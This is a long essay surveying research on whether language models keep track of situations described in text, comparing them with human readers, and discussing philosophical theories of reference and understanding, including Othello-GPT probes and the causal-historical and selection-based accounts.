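*Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (2023) gives an everyday example of a situation model. After reading "the fish ate the worm", a person knows that the worm is dead and can guess that the fish had been hungry. A language model could reflect the same knowledge by assigning a low probability to a continuation in which the worm crawls away.

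A language model meets the third criterion if it predicts the same things will happen after two descriptions of the same scene. It can usually distinguish "beneath them" from "beneath it", since both words are in its input, and this doesn't count against it. The compression test in the taxi and Othello studies measured whether the predictions matched. The Othello network trained on random games passed, while GPT-4 often failed on seating puzzles.

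However, people also rely on wording when a description fits several situations. In a 1982 experiment by Mani and Johnson-Laird, people read descriptions of objects laid out on a plane. "A is to the left of B" and "C is to the right of B" allow only the order A B C. If the second sentence is instead "C is to the right of A", the order could be A B C or A C B. When a description allowed only one layout, people remembered the gist better and more often thought they had read sentences that weren't in the description but followed from it. When it allowed more than one, they remembered the exact words better. They seem to have built a situation model only when the description allowed a single layout.

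The seating puzzles also left two arrangements open, so GPT-4 failed on a kind of text that people handle differently from text that fixes a single arrangement. The tasks aren't equivalent, because Mani and Johnson-Laird tested memory, while GPT-4 could consult the statements as it judged them. But Mani and Johnson-Laird's result weakens the case for using dynamic semantics to describe actual readers, who may remember the text instead of keeping every situation compatible with it, as an ideal listener would.

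A model that met the fourth criterion would be more like a person but would not read any better. The pattern of slowdowns can still help show how facts are stored. In a set of memory experiments, people learned where objects were, for example that the hotel and the museum each had a potted palm and that the museum also had a pay phone. They took longer to recognise a fact about the palm the more places it was in, but having several objects in one place did not slow them down. If they had stored separate sentences, repeating "museum" should have slowed them as much as repeating "palm". They had apparently grouped the facts by place, with one situation model for each.

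### How shallow readers can be

These criteria could be too strict if people often fail to meet them. Since *Good enough representations in language comprehension* (2002), some psychologists have argued that readers and listeners do only as much work as the task requires. *The 'Good Enough' Approach to Language Comprehension* (Ferreira and Patson, 2007) reviews the evidence. When researchers asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answered "two", although the ark was Noah's. When asked where the authorities should bury the survivors of an accident, most people also failed to notice that survivors are alive.

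People misread simple grammar too. After reading "While Mary bathed the baby played in the crib", most people say yes when asked whether Mary bathed the baby. The sentence actually means that the baby played while Mary washed herself. Most people also recalled that Mary bathed the baby when researchers asked them to repeat the sentence, so the question hadn't suggested the idea. In another study, college students heard sentences such as "the dog was bitten by the man" and had to name who did the biting. A surprisingly large share named the dog, even though the recording was clear and they had little time pressure. They seem to have assumed that the first noun names the one who acts, or that the more likely event happened.

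The approach has had mixed support from later experiments, and it doesn't imply that people never build detailed models. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) describes a 1993 study by Albrecht and O'Brien in which readers immediately noticed when a sentence conflicted with something much earlier in the story, even though it fitted the sentences just before it. How deeply people process a text also depends on why they are reading it. People told to proofread, for example, stopped inferring why a character had phoned the dentist.

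So a single failure can't show that a language model lacks what readers have, since people who wrongly think that Mary bathed the baby still understand English. The same evidence makes it harder to treat the human average as a measure of comprehension, because a low score may reflect how little effort the task required.

### Forty-eight readers and a story about tidying up

Most studies of entity tracking in language models have not tested people. Drożdż and Heilbron gave the same kind of stories to people and models. A program generated the stories from templates in which someone tidies a room, moving everyday objects between a bag, a basket, a box and a drawer. People read stories at four levels of difficulty, ranging from one object going into one container to three objects moving among three containers, with the moves interleaved. Only the models were given a fifth level, with four objects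 and four containers.

The 48 participants were native English speakers. They had up to 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to respond. In the explicit task, they had to name an object's final place. In the implicit task, they chose between two continuations, one of which had the character pick up the object from the wrong container. Drożdż and Heilbron excluded anyone who scored below 50% on a task, which left 41 people in the explicit task and 43 in the implicit task.

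| Task for readers | Simplest stories | Hardest stories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the place | 87.2% | 65.0% | 75.3% |
| Choose a continuation | 89.0% | 76.0% | 79.3% |

Each step up in complexity reduced the odds of a correct response by about a third. More complex stories are also longer, so Drożdż and Heilbron varied which object they asked about. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference, but complexity still had an effect. People seem to have struggled more with the number of things to track than with the amount of text.

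The implicit task tests models by comparing the probabilities they give to the two continuations. On this task, the Pythia models matched people from 410 million weights upwards. Like people, they did worse on more complex stories. In the OLMo 2 family, this drop shrank from 18 percentage points at 1 billion weights to 7 at 13 billion. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, both released in 2024 with about 70 billion weights, were close to perfect at every level of complexity.

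To test whether the models relied on where things usually go, Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with invented words such as "kel" and "pothlard", or with things that can't go into a drawer, such as a volcano or happiness. The models assigned these stories far lower probabilities, by a factor of at least 10¹⁷ for the invented words, but their accuracy stayed within three percentage points of that on the original stories. A model can't have learned from other texts that kels belong in boxes, so it must have taken the answer from the story.

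### What the stories leave out

How the models compare with people depends on the form of the question. The Pythia models did no better than chance when they had to name the place, as expected of models not trained to answer questions. With that training, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 65.6%, below the human average, and the 32-billion version scored 93.5%. The training raised scores on the explicit task by up to 52.4 points but did not improve scores on the implicit tasks. The smaller models apparently had information they could not put into an answer.

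The time limits also affect the comparison. Drożdż and Heilbron wanted to test ordinary reading, not puzzle-solving, and the limits discouraged people from taking notes or asking a chatbot. But readers answered from memory after seeing the story once, while a transformer can attend to every earlier word as it answers. Part of the models' advantage may therefore come from still having the text available.

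A more serious limitation is that a reader could answer every sample story that Drożdż and Heilbron print for the explicit task by finding the last sentence that moves or places the object and naming the container it went into. This rule doesn't require keeping track of the other objects or inferring any unstated fact. It works as well for a kel as for a key, so the invented words rule out the use of a schema but not a lookup. Worse performance on more complex stories doesn't rule out a lookup either, because extra objects and containers also give it more chances to go wrong.

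Some of the implicit items may have been easier still. In at least three of the printed examples, the wrong continuation has the character take the object from a container that the story never mentioned. A model that only gives higher probability to words already in the story would tend to get these right. That shortcut makes the 410-million-parameter threshold less certain, though it can't explain all the results, since the smallest Pythia model was close to chance.

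The sweatshirt experiment suggests a better test, in which an object moves without being named. None of the sample stories includes this. If Anna puts the key in her bag and then carries the bag to the kitchen, the key is in the kitchen, but a rule that relies on the last sentence about the key would miss this. Researchers could also ask why Anna took the key, or whether she had it before or after the phone rang. Drożdż and Heilbron do not claim human-level comprehension of longer texts. They point out that much larger models had fallen short of people at finding plot holes, a task that depends heavily on causes and motives. They compared only how often people and models were wrong, not whether they made the same mistakes, and did not examine the models' activations.

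### Who moved the object, and who knows

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested OLMo 2 and Pythia models on stories in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it, sometimes while the first isn't watching. The models had to complete sentences about where the object was at the start and the end, who first put it down and who moved it. They also had to predict where the first character would look for it, a standard test of whether someone understands that others can have false beliefs.

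The models generally learned to report the facts of the story earlier in training, and more accurately, than to predict where the first character would look. This makes sense because a reader has to know where an object is to recognise that someone else is wrong about it. But the Pythia models stayed at chance on the belief questions at every size tested. The same family had matched people on the tidying stories, so following an object through a short text is evidently a small part of what a reader does with a story.

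Rivière and colleagues then asked about the character who had moved the object and therefore always knew where it was. The largest OLMo 2 model they tested, with 13 billion weights, was more likely to give the old location when the other character had missed the move. Its predictions also changed when the question contained "thinks". A coherent situation model would keep the two characters' knowledge separate. This failure resembles the error with the pills, where removing one pill affected the model's answer about another.

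### Reading times and brain responses

Reading times offer another way to compare models with readers. According to surprisal theory, the time people spend on a word increases in proportion to its surprisal, −log p, where p is the word's probability in its context. Language models compute these probabilities, and their training reduces −log p. If models and readers have the same expectations about a situation, the models' surprisal should predict where readers slow down.

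Language models predict human reading times to some extent, but the link has little to do with the situations a text describes. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports the finding in its title. An n-gram model predicts the next word from only the few words before it, so it can't use the fact that a chest was emptied a page ago. If such a model fits reading times best, reading times must depend largely on local word patterns, and a good fit would be no evidence that a larger model tracks the story as a reader does.

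A study cited in the same paper found that better language models do match another measure more closely, the N400. This electrical brain response is usually larger for words that fit their context badly, but it doesn't always reflect who did what to whom. In an experiment that Ferreira and Patson describe, people read a sentence in which a fox shot a poacher. The oddity didn't affect the N400, apparently because readers first took the poacher to have shot the fox. It did affect a later brain response that usually accompanies the reanalysis of grammar. A model could therefore match the N400 closely and still make the same mistake about who did what.

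The clearest difference appears when people read a text twice. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking* (2024) reports that when the model's context included the first reading, surprisal fell almost to zero and no longer predicted how long people took to reread the text, probably because the model could copy the earlier text. People don't remember a text word for word after one reading. In the turtle experiment, they confused two sentences because they remembered the scene but not the wording. A transformer with the text in its context has the exact wording, whether or not it also represents the scene.

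Researchers could make a more direct comparison by giving a model the classic materials. Using the jogging stories, they could check whether the model assigns a higher probability to a later sentence about the sweatshirt when John is wearing it. They could also measure whether the model is more likely to continue with the fact that water extinguishes fire after a sentence about pouring water on the bonfire than after one about leaving the bucket beside it.

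### What embodied accounts add

Even a model that passed all these tests might lack something that human situation models contain. Zwaan recalls that a reviewer of a 1999 manuscript about the five dimensions asked, "What is IN those event nodes?" The theory described events and the links between them, but the events were only empty nodes, so a diagram could show that one event caused another without showing what either was like.

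According to embodied accounts of comprehension, readers partly re-create what it would be like to see, hear or do the things described. In an experiment by Zwaan and colleagues, people read that an egg was in a carton or in a skillet, then saw a picture and had to say whether the sentence had mentioned the pictured object. They recognised a whole egg faster after the carton sentence and a fried egg faster after the skillet sentence. Neither sentence states the egg's shape, so a representation such as in(egg, skillet) would not predict the difference.

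Zwaan cites direct replications of this result, but not every similar finding has been replicated. Hambric, Sides and colleagues (2026) tried to repeat a Portuguese experiment in which people who read about a bowling ball falling on a tomato were faster to recognise a picture of a smashed tomato. They found no such effect in their preregistered English version. Readers may form a visual representation only in some cases.

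The egg experiment suggests that people represent the fact that eggs in skillets are usually broken in a partly visual form. A language model can learn the same fact from text, so the experiment doesn't identify a fact that text can't supply. Whether comprehension requires the visual form is a separate question, and Zwaan treats it as a matter of degree. In one of his examples, a high jumper clears a bar and injures his neck. Someone who has never seen the sport can say how the injury happened. Someone who has seen it can picture the athlete going over backwards and landing on his neck, and someone who has done such a jump may also feel what it was like. Each of them understands more than the last, but the first understands enough to answer a typical comprehension question.

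By that standard, the tests described above measure a real but fairly shallow part of comprehension. Another classic experiment shows how much a reader's own knowledge can add to a text. People read vague instructions for arranging things into groups, or perhaps a single pile. They could follow the grammar but didn't know what the things were. The two-word title "Washing Clothes" made the passage clear because the readers already knew what laundry was.

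## Whether an internal state fixes what words refer to

Without its title, the passage about washing clothes could just as well be instructions for sorting papers. Someone could memorise every step without knowing what the steps were about. A language model's record of a world state may also fit more than one subject, just as one small network could track either a lamp or a ferry. If so, something other than the record has to determine what the model's words refer to.

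### Two games with the same transcripts

In noughts and crosses, two players take turns marking squares on a three-by-three grid, and the first to complete a line of three wins. In a second game, the players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9 without repeats, and the first to hold three numbers that sum to 15 wins. The two games have the same structure. To see this, write the numbers in a grid like this:

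```
2  7  6
9  5  1
4  3  8
```

Every row, column and diagonal sums to 15, and no other set of three different numbers from 1 to 9 does. Picking 5 therefore gives a player the same chances as taking the centre square.

Suppose that someone records both games with the letters a to i, going through the grid from left to right and top to bottom. The letter a stands for the top left square in one game and for the number 2 in the other. The transcript "e a c i g" then describes a game of either kind:

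| Letter | Player | Noughts and crosses | Number game |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | First | Centre | 5 |
| a | Second | Top left | 2 |
| c | First | Top right | 6 |
| i | Second | Bottom right | 8 |
| g | First | Bottom left, which completes a diagonal | 4, which makes 5 + 6 + 4 = 15 |

A network trained on such transcripts must track which letters each player holds to predict when a game will end. A researcher could fit one probe to read who holds the top right square and another for who holds the number 6. The two probes would have identical weights and scores, because only the names of the answers differ. If the researcher changed the activations so that c belonged to the other player, the network's new prediction would be right for both games. No experiment on the network alone can show that its record is about squares rather than numbers.

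Facts outside the network might determine what the letters refer to. For example, the transcripts may come from people who drew grids, or a developer may have rewarded the network for being right about a grid. A letter may also refer to a square only if whoever produces it means a square. Philosophers have developed each of these ideas into a theory of reference and applied it to language models.

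### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised this difficulty in 1928. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had argued a year earlier that what people know about the physical world is mostly its structure. Newman replied that this would amount to knowing almost nothing, because for any structure, the members of any collection of the right size stand in relations that have that structure.

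If we number nine teacups from 1 to 9 in any order and call three cups "aligned" when their numbers sum to 15, the cups have the structure of a noughts-and-crosses board without being moved. From the fact that the cups can be related in this way, we learn only how many there are. Similarly, the fact that a network's activations share some structure with a chest and its contents means little unless there are limits on which relations count.

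A common reply is to count only relations that matter independently of the comparison. Lying in a straight line is a real spatial relation, while "aligned" is an invention. This restriction excludes the teacups but not the number game, because summing to 15 is an ordinary relation between numbers. It also doesn't settle which letter refers to which square. Rotating or reflecting the board keeps every line intact, so there are eight ways to match the letters to the squares.

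According to Mallory's *Representation in LLMs*, relations between vectors (the lists of numbers inside a network) represent relations between things only if the network has operations that use them. Attention is such an operation, because it compares vectors with one another. Williams also thinks that a structural match must meet further requirements to give a state its content, and considers it "a live empirical possibility" that models trained only on text meet them. These conditions rule out patterns that only a researcher would notice. But a network trained on the game transcripts would use the same relations whichever game the transcripts came from.

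Ordinary text contains many more clues, but an argument by Hilary Putnam shows that even unlimited text leaves other interpretations open. Suppose Anna holds a key and Ben doesn't. Let "Anna" refer to Ben and "Ben" to Anna, and let "holds the key" apply to a person whenever the other one holds it. "Anna holds the key" is now about Ben, and it is still true because the other person, Anna, holds the key. Any number of names and predicates can be reinterpreted this way without changing which sentences are true. Rejecting the new reading as contrived requires a preference for natural readings, which the text doesn't supply.

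### Colours, directions and places

Even if structure alone can't fix reference, the more of the world's structure a model learns from text, the fewer natural interpretations remain. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues tested how much of the structure of colour models learn from text. They compared the vectors for colour words in text-trained models with the colours' positions in CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people.

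One of their methods compared distances across many pairs of colours. Red and orange look more alike than red and blue, so the vectors for "red" and "orange" should also be closer together than those for "red" and "blue". This method used no trained probe, so a probe can't have created the match. Their other method fitted a linear map between the two spaces. Both methods showed a significant correspondence, which was closer for warm colours than for cool ones. The way people use the words, for example in fixed phrases, explained part of the variation.

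How different two colours look is a natural relation, so this result is stronger than a match with teacups. But distances alone don't determine which colour is which, because a mirror image of the colour space has the same distances. The real colour space is somewhat asymmetric, which helps to rule out such swaps, but only to the extent that the model's vectors reproduce the asymmetry.

Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) gave models a few examples of how words match a simple world. For directions, the world was a small text grid, and the examples paired positions with words such as "left". For colours, the models had to match words to amounts of red, green and blue. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the example of "cyan" and [0, 100, 100]. The largest version of GPT-3 could extend the mapping to some words not in the examples, while smaller models did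 poorly.

GPT-3's training text might have included similar grids and colour codes. Patel and Pavlick therefore also rotated the worlds, which kept the relations between the words but changed what each one named. For example, "north" might now name the right-hand side of the grid, with "south" still opposite it. In another control, they assigned the words at random. A model that had memorised the usual mapping should fail in both controls, whereas one that uses the relations between the words should do well in the rotated worlds and fail in the random ones. The largest model did better in the rotated worlds than in the random ones, which is evidence that it used those relations.

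The same result also illustrates Newman's objection. If a model calls the right-hand side north after a few examples, then those examples, not the structure it learned from text, fixed which side is north. The grids and colour codes were also text, so the experiment linked words to a description of a space rather than to the space itself.

Gurnee and Tegmark's evidence about places has a similar limit. The table compares their probes' R² scores on two sizes of the language model Llama-2 with the floors Garg calculated from the names' spelling.

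| Places | Spelling alone | Probe, 7 billion weights | Probe, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The results for the United States follow the same pattern as those for the world, with both probes well above the floor. Spelling may explain the New York result, because many of the city's place names contain a borough or a number, which a probe can learn to use. Gurnee and Tegmark also tested their probes on boroughs left out of the fitting, where they did only slightly better than chance. The probes did best relative to spelling on the release dates of creative works, where spelling alone reached 0.16 and the larger model reached 0.89.

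But a score of 0.91 can't show that the model represents the actual world instead of a mirror image. If Wh + b gives a city's coordinates, let M be the operation that swaps east and west. A researcher who had labelled the cities with mirrored coordinates would have found the probe

M(Wh + b) = (MW)h + Mb

This is also a linear probe, with the same accuracy. The model's activations contain the relations between places that a map would show, and the researcher's labels determine the map's orientation.

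### Words with a history

One response is that reference never depended on internal structure. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. In one, ants happen to trace it in the sand, and the pattern isn't about anyone. In the other, Luke, a logic student, texts it to someone just after reading it in a short, unreliable article. His message is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem, but it is still about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano.

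Luke has never met Peano, and the one substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. His word still refers to Peano because he took it from a community whose use of the name traces back to Peano. This is a causal-historical theory of reference, which Putnam and the philosopher Saul Kripke made influential in the 1970s. Putnam also noted that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them calls an elm a beech, the statement is false, so their word "beech" still refers to beeches. They rely on the rest of the community, including people who know about trees, to fix what the word refers to.

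Mandelkern and Linzen's argument for language models has three steps:

1. A word's history connects it to its referent, and the speaker needs no experience of the referent or accurate beliefs about it.
2. The text that models train on consists of words with such histories.
3. If a model belongs to the community that uses a word, the model's use of the word therefore refers too.

They defend the first step at length but don't claim to have shown that models belong to the community. They note that models use language in ordinary ways, which favours counting them as members. They also imagine Izzy, who spends his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a text screen. If Izzy learned to write normal messages, most people would say that his words referred to things outside the chamber, even though he had only encountered text.

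According to the theory, c refers to the top right square if the transcripts came from people who drew grids, and to 6 if they came from people who picked numbers. The networks could be identical in both cases, just as Putnam's two people are physically identical but mean different liquids by "water". If the transcripts came from both groups, the reference may be indeterminate. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that training on text from many communities could make reference indeterminate, but think this also happens to people on a smaller scale.

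World states therefore have almost no role in this theory. A model could refer to a chest without recording its contents, and even a perfect record would not make symbols without a history refer to anything. World states might matter indirectly if belonging to a community required drawing roughly the right inferences from its words. Mandelkern and Linzen consider this requirement but don't see it as a problem, because language models are best at learning connections between words.

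The main objection comes from Kripke's own account. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark got the name from a community but isn't using it to refer to the emperor. Kripke concluded that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they got it from. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, since children use names successfully without being able to explain what reference is. They leave open whether a language model can have even that slight an intention.

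### States selected for what they track

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what makes a model's internal states represent anything, and apply theories that philosophers developed to explain representation in animals. On these theories, a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and has a function it can fail to perform. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke isn't a representation, because it has no such function and so can't be wrong.

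One account of function comes from biology. A heart's function is to pump blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping it. Similarly, some cells in the visual system have the function of detecting edges because doing so helped animals in the past. If one of these cells fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene. On this account, a state in a language model is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and training selected the state for doing so.

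The first condition is fairly easy to meet, because people write about things they have dealt with or heard about. Most people's knowledge of enriched uranium also comes indirectly, from other people. The second condition is harder to meet. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the next token, so a sceptic can say that the only function of its states is to track text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply mainly by pointing to preference tuning, a later stage of training on pairs of answers that people have ranked. If the judges prefer the more accurate answer, training makes that answer more likely and the other less likely. States that help the model get facts right then persist because they carry information about those facts. The reply requires only that the model's states now have a standard of accuracy that depends on the world, so the model can still make many mistakes.

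They argue more cautiously that pre-training can sometimes be enough. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model can often keep track of the situation more efficiently than it can memorise texts. Their main example is Othello-GPT. They conclude that its record of the board has the function of carrying information about the actual state of the game. But Othello has fixed rules and a small set of pieces, and they expect pre-training to produce this kind of function only in limited domains.

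On this theory, an untrained network whose random weights happened to match a trained model's exactly would give the same answers, but its states would represent nothing, because nothing had selected them. Adding images is not enough either. CLIP is trained only to match pictures with captions, so Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that it refers to the world. They have the same doubt about a language model attached to a robot but not trained on the results of the robot's actions.

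The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that pre-training produces most of what makes language models impressive, so it would be odd if preference tuning, a fairly marginal procedure, were what gave their words meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive and having meaning are separate matters. Very simple animals have states that represent things, and a complex system might produce impressive outputs that mean nothing.

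If the person who records games of noughts and crosses sometimes writes down the wrong square, pre-training still rewards the network for predicting the written letter. Training therefore selects the network's internal record of the grid for matching the transcript, so the record is accurate only when the transcript is. This weakens the argument from pre-training, except where the text can't be wrong, as when a program generates the transcripts without errors.

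Preference tuning has a similar problem, because judges reward answers they believe to be true and would also reward a false belief they all shared. In a comment on a later blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until they guide behaviour successfully, and that people decide what counts as success in both cases. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that judges who check their facts still favour true answers overall, and that selection doesn't have to be perfect to give a state a function. This reply is stronger when the reward depends on something other than opinion, such as whether a program runs or a robot picks up the right cup.

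Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish reference from four other things that researchers call grounding, such as links between words and sensory representations. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects more generally that all four are only descriptions of how representations might relate to something, and that a philosophical account of reference just adds a fifth. But researchers can still use a description of grounding to find out whether a representation is grounded, even though the description doesn't ground anything itself, just as biologists can use a description of digestion to find out whether an animal digests its food.

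Recovered world states matter more for this theory than for the causal-historical one, because this theory requires states that carry information and that the system uses. Interventions are therefore relevant evidence, but they don't show why a state persisted through training, and the same intervention would work on the network whose weights arose by chance. For the two games, a defender of the theory has to appeal to the history of the transcripts, as Mandelkern and Linzen do.

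In the blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's states may represent things that don't match human concepts. Othello-GPT's use of "mine" and "yours" is a mild example.

### Speakers who mean something

Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that what language models write is literally meaningless. They argue that words have a meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions.

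Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It turns out to be a cricket bat. Everyone else can see this, so they naturally take Sita to mean a cricket bat, which would make the sentence true. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would call what Sita said false, because Sita meant the animal. They extend the point to all words, since any set of marks could belong to countless possible languages and something must connect a speaker to one of them.

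This doesn't require conscious reflection. They define an implicit belief as a system of internal units that correspond to things and whose properties vary systematically with the properties of those things, and an implicit intention as a connection from such representations to behaviour. Sita has separate concepts for the two kinds of bat, and the one that led Sita to say "bat" determines what the word meant.

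For the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model gives "bat" the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. They add that transformers can process proteins or brain scans as easily as words, so nothing in a transformer indicates that its input is language. A model learns from training only which tokens follow which. On their view, if it writes that a bat is a mammal that can fly, there is no fact about which kind of bat it means. Readers supply what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call an "ersatz meaning", which can still help them learn things.

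The claim about vectors is true only of a model's embeddings. After the first attention layer, the activations at "bat" can depend on whether the text has mentioned caves or cricket, so a model can represent the animal and the cricket bat differently. The studies of world states raise a larger problem for the second premise, because they have found something close to implicit attitudes as Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe them. For instance, Othello-GPT's record of the board varies with the discs and affects the network's moves.

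Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that a model asked for directions from Jackson Heights to New York University has no memories of either place to consult. The probes for places around the world count against this as a general claim about models, but the example is well chosen because both places are in New York City, where Gurnee and Tegmark's probes didn't clearly predict location better than spelling did.

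Hattiangadi and Schoubye's best defence is that units which vary with discs on squares would vary equally well with something else. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. If this community produced exactly the same texts, a model trained on them would have the same weights as one trained on English. This extends the problem of the two games to a whole language. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use it against Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who compare language models to photocopiers. A copy of a book has meaning although the copier intends nothing, and Lederman and Mahowald think a model's words have meaning because the model is sensitive to whether text is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a model trained on English* would write the same words, so it is sensitive only to patterns in the text.

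Mandelkern and Linzen can accept this. On their theory, the two models refer to different things even though their weights are the same, because their training texts have different histories. It would also be harder than it first appears for speakers of English* to produce the same texts. If "rain" meant snow, snow would have to fill gutters and make people open umbrellas, or else "gutter" and "umbrella" would need new meanings too. As text contains more of the world's structure, an alternative set of meanings has to resemble the original more closely.

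The defence also applies to Sita. If only patterns inside a head mattered, Sita's concept of a bat would have other interpretations too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept the externalist view that people can refer to things without knowing what fixes the reference, so they must explain why outside facts can give content to Sita's concepts but not to a model's internal states. Their explanation is that models have no concepts, but the experiments on world states make this hard to assume without further argument.

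### Which theories the evidence affects

The experiments count most against Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise, since it depends partly on what models store and how they use it. They don't affect the first premise, which rests on judgements about speakers such as Sita. Someone who thinks real intentions require consciousness or goals can accept all the experimental results and still deny that models have real intentions.

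Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory has some support, because models have internal states of the kind it requires. Its claim about selection is largely untested. Researchers could test it by finding cases where common text is factually wrong and checking whether preference tuning for accuracy moves a model's internal states towards the facts or only changes its answers.

The causal-historical theory gives the same answer whatever the experiments show. The experiments don't affect Newman's objection either, because it is a point of logic, although the studies of colours and places show that the structure learned from text is much richer than that of nine teacups. Wu (2026) notes in *Map Users and Mapmakers* that each theory of content needs its own premises, which a successful probe doesn't supply.

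None of these theories directly refutes Bender and Koller, who asked whether a system can learn the relation between words and what they mean. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that their own question is only whether a model's words stand in that relation. A speaker's words can do so even if the speaker hasn't learned the relation. For example, Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano, though Luke couldn't tell him apart from Gödel.

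## Whether tracking a state amounts to understanding

Luke can refer to Peano while understanding almost nothing of Peano's work, so knowing what a model's words refer to would not establish how much the model understands. The computer scientist Andrew Ng thinks the Othello results support the claim that language models understand the world to some extent. Kenneth Li, who led the original study, accepts the same results but declines to make that claim.

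In *Does AI Understand the World?*, Ng (2023) treats the question as philosophical because there is no agreed scientific test for understanding. But Ng calls Othello-GPT "a compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models" and has little doubt that models trained on human text build them too. Ng also points out that a model trained to follow instructions in English can follow them in other languages. This is weaker evidence, because a model could do that by representing equivalent words in different languages similarly, without representing the situations they describe.

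In The Gradient, Li concludes from the story of the crow and its birdseed only that the crow has a record of the game that people can read and change. Li then lists things beyond the positions of the discs that the crow may be missing, such as what makes a good move, what it means to play a game, and that someone might play badly on purpose to cheer up a friend. Ng could accept the whole list, since Ng's claim is qualified by "to some extent". It remains open whether a correct record of the board, used to choose moves, is already a kind of understanding or only something that understanding requires.

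### Concepts, states and principles

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's internal record of a state is a kind of understanding. They start from the idea, common among philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They distinguish three kinds of understanding and look for different evidence of each inside a network.

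| Understanding of | What the model connects | Evidence inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Different descriptions of the same thing | A direction in the activations that responds to the thing however the text describes it, responds most strongly to that thing alone, and affects the output |
| The state of the world | Concepts that a fact links | Learned links between such directions, or a record that the network updates and uses |
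| Principles | Many facts that follow from one rule | A mechanism that computes the answer, including for new cases |

Their main example of a concept is the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers found a direction in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they fixed the direction's strength at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge. A learned link from this direction to one for San Francisco would represent an unchanging fact about the world.

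For principles, they describe a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, in which numbers start again from 0 after 112. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which becomes 13. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. It had learned to treat numbers as angles on a circle, so that adding numbers means adding angles and passing 112 leads back to 0. To find a + b, it scores each possible answer c roughly as follows:

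score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The sum runs over five values of k, each of which sets how fast the numbers go round the circle. The right answer gets the maximum of 1 from every k. The table illustrates why one value is not enough, using k = 1 and k = 40 for 55 + 71.

| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | −0.61 | 0.39 |
| 61 | −0.89 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

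The figures of 1.00 for the two wrong answers are rounded up from 0.998, so neither value of k clearly picks out 13 on its own, but the total does. Researchers disabled this mechanism and the rest of the network separately, which let them follow how the network moved from memorised sums to a general method. Beckmann and Queloz count this as understanding the principle behind the sums.

They place Othello-GPT in the middle category and call its understanding "dynamic" because it revises its record of the board after every move. The link between the bridge and San Francisco, by contrast, stays fixed after training.

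Beckmann and Queloz also consider a sceptic who compares Othello-GPT to a climate model. A researcher could find jet streams in the climate model's calculations, but nobody would say that the model understands them. Beckmann and Queloz reply that a linear probe can read the board state from Othello-GPT's activations, that the probe's directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, and that changing this internal record of the board changes the predicted moves.

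This reply weakens the comparison less than they suggest. The average westerly wind at a given height and latitude is a weighted sum of a climate model's variables. Neighbouring places are neighbours in the model's grid, and strengthening the wind in the model would change the weather it forecasts. If the climate model still doesn't seem to understand anything, understanding must require more than a readable record that the system uses. Othello-GPT learned its record from data, while people wrote the climate model's equations, but this is a difference in where the record came from.

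Beckmann and Queloz compare Othello-GPT to the fruit flies that biologists study, because its world is small, closed and fully visible. They caution that tracking 64 squares doesn't show a model could track an open-ended and noisy world. They didn't test whether the network uses the board-like arrangement of the probe's directions, and a weaker version of that arrangement appears even for random transformations of the moves. They also suspect that the network relies less on its record of the board near the end of a game.

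Their argument that the network trained on championship games has a more integrated grasp of the board is doubtful. They infer this from its predictions, which depended on discs far from the move, but the same network failed the compression test completely.

### Rules of thumb and reliable answers

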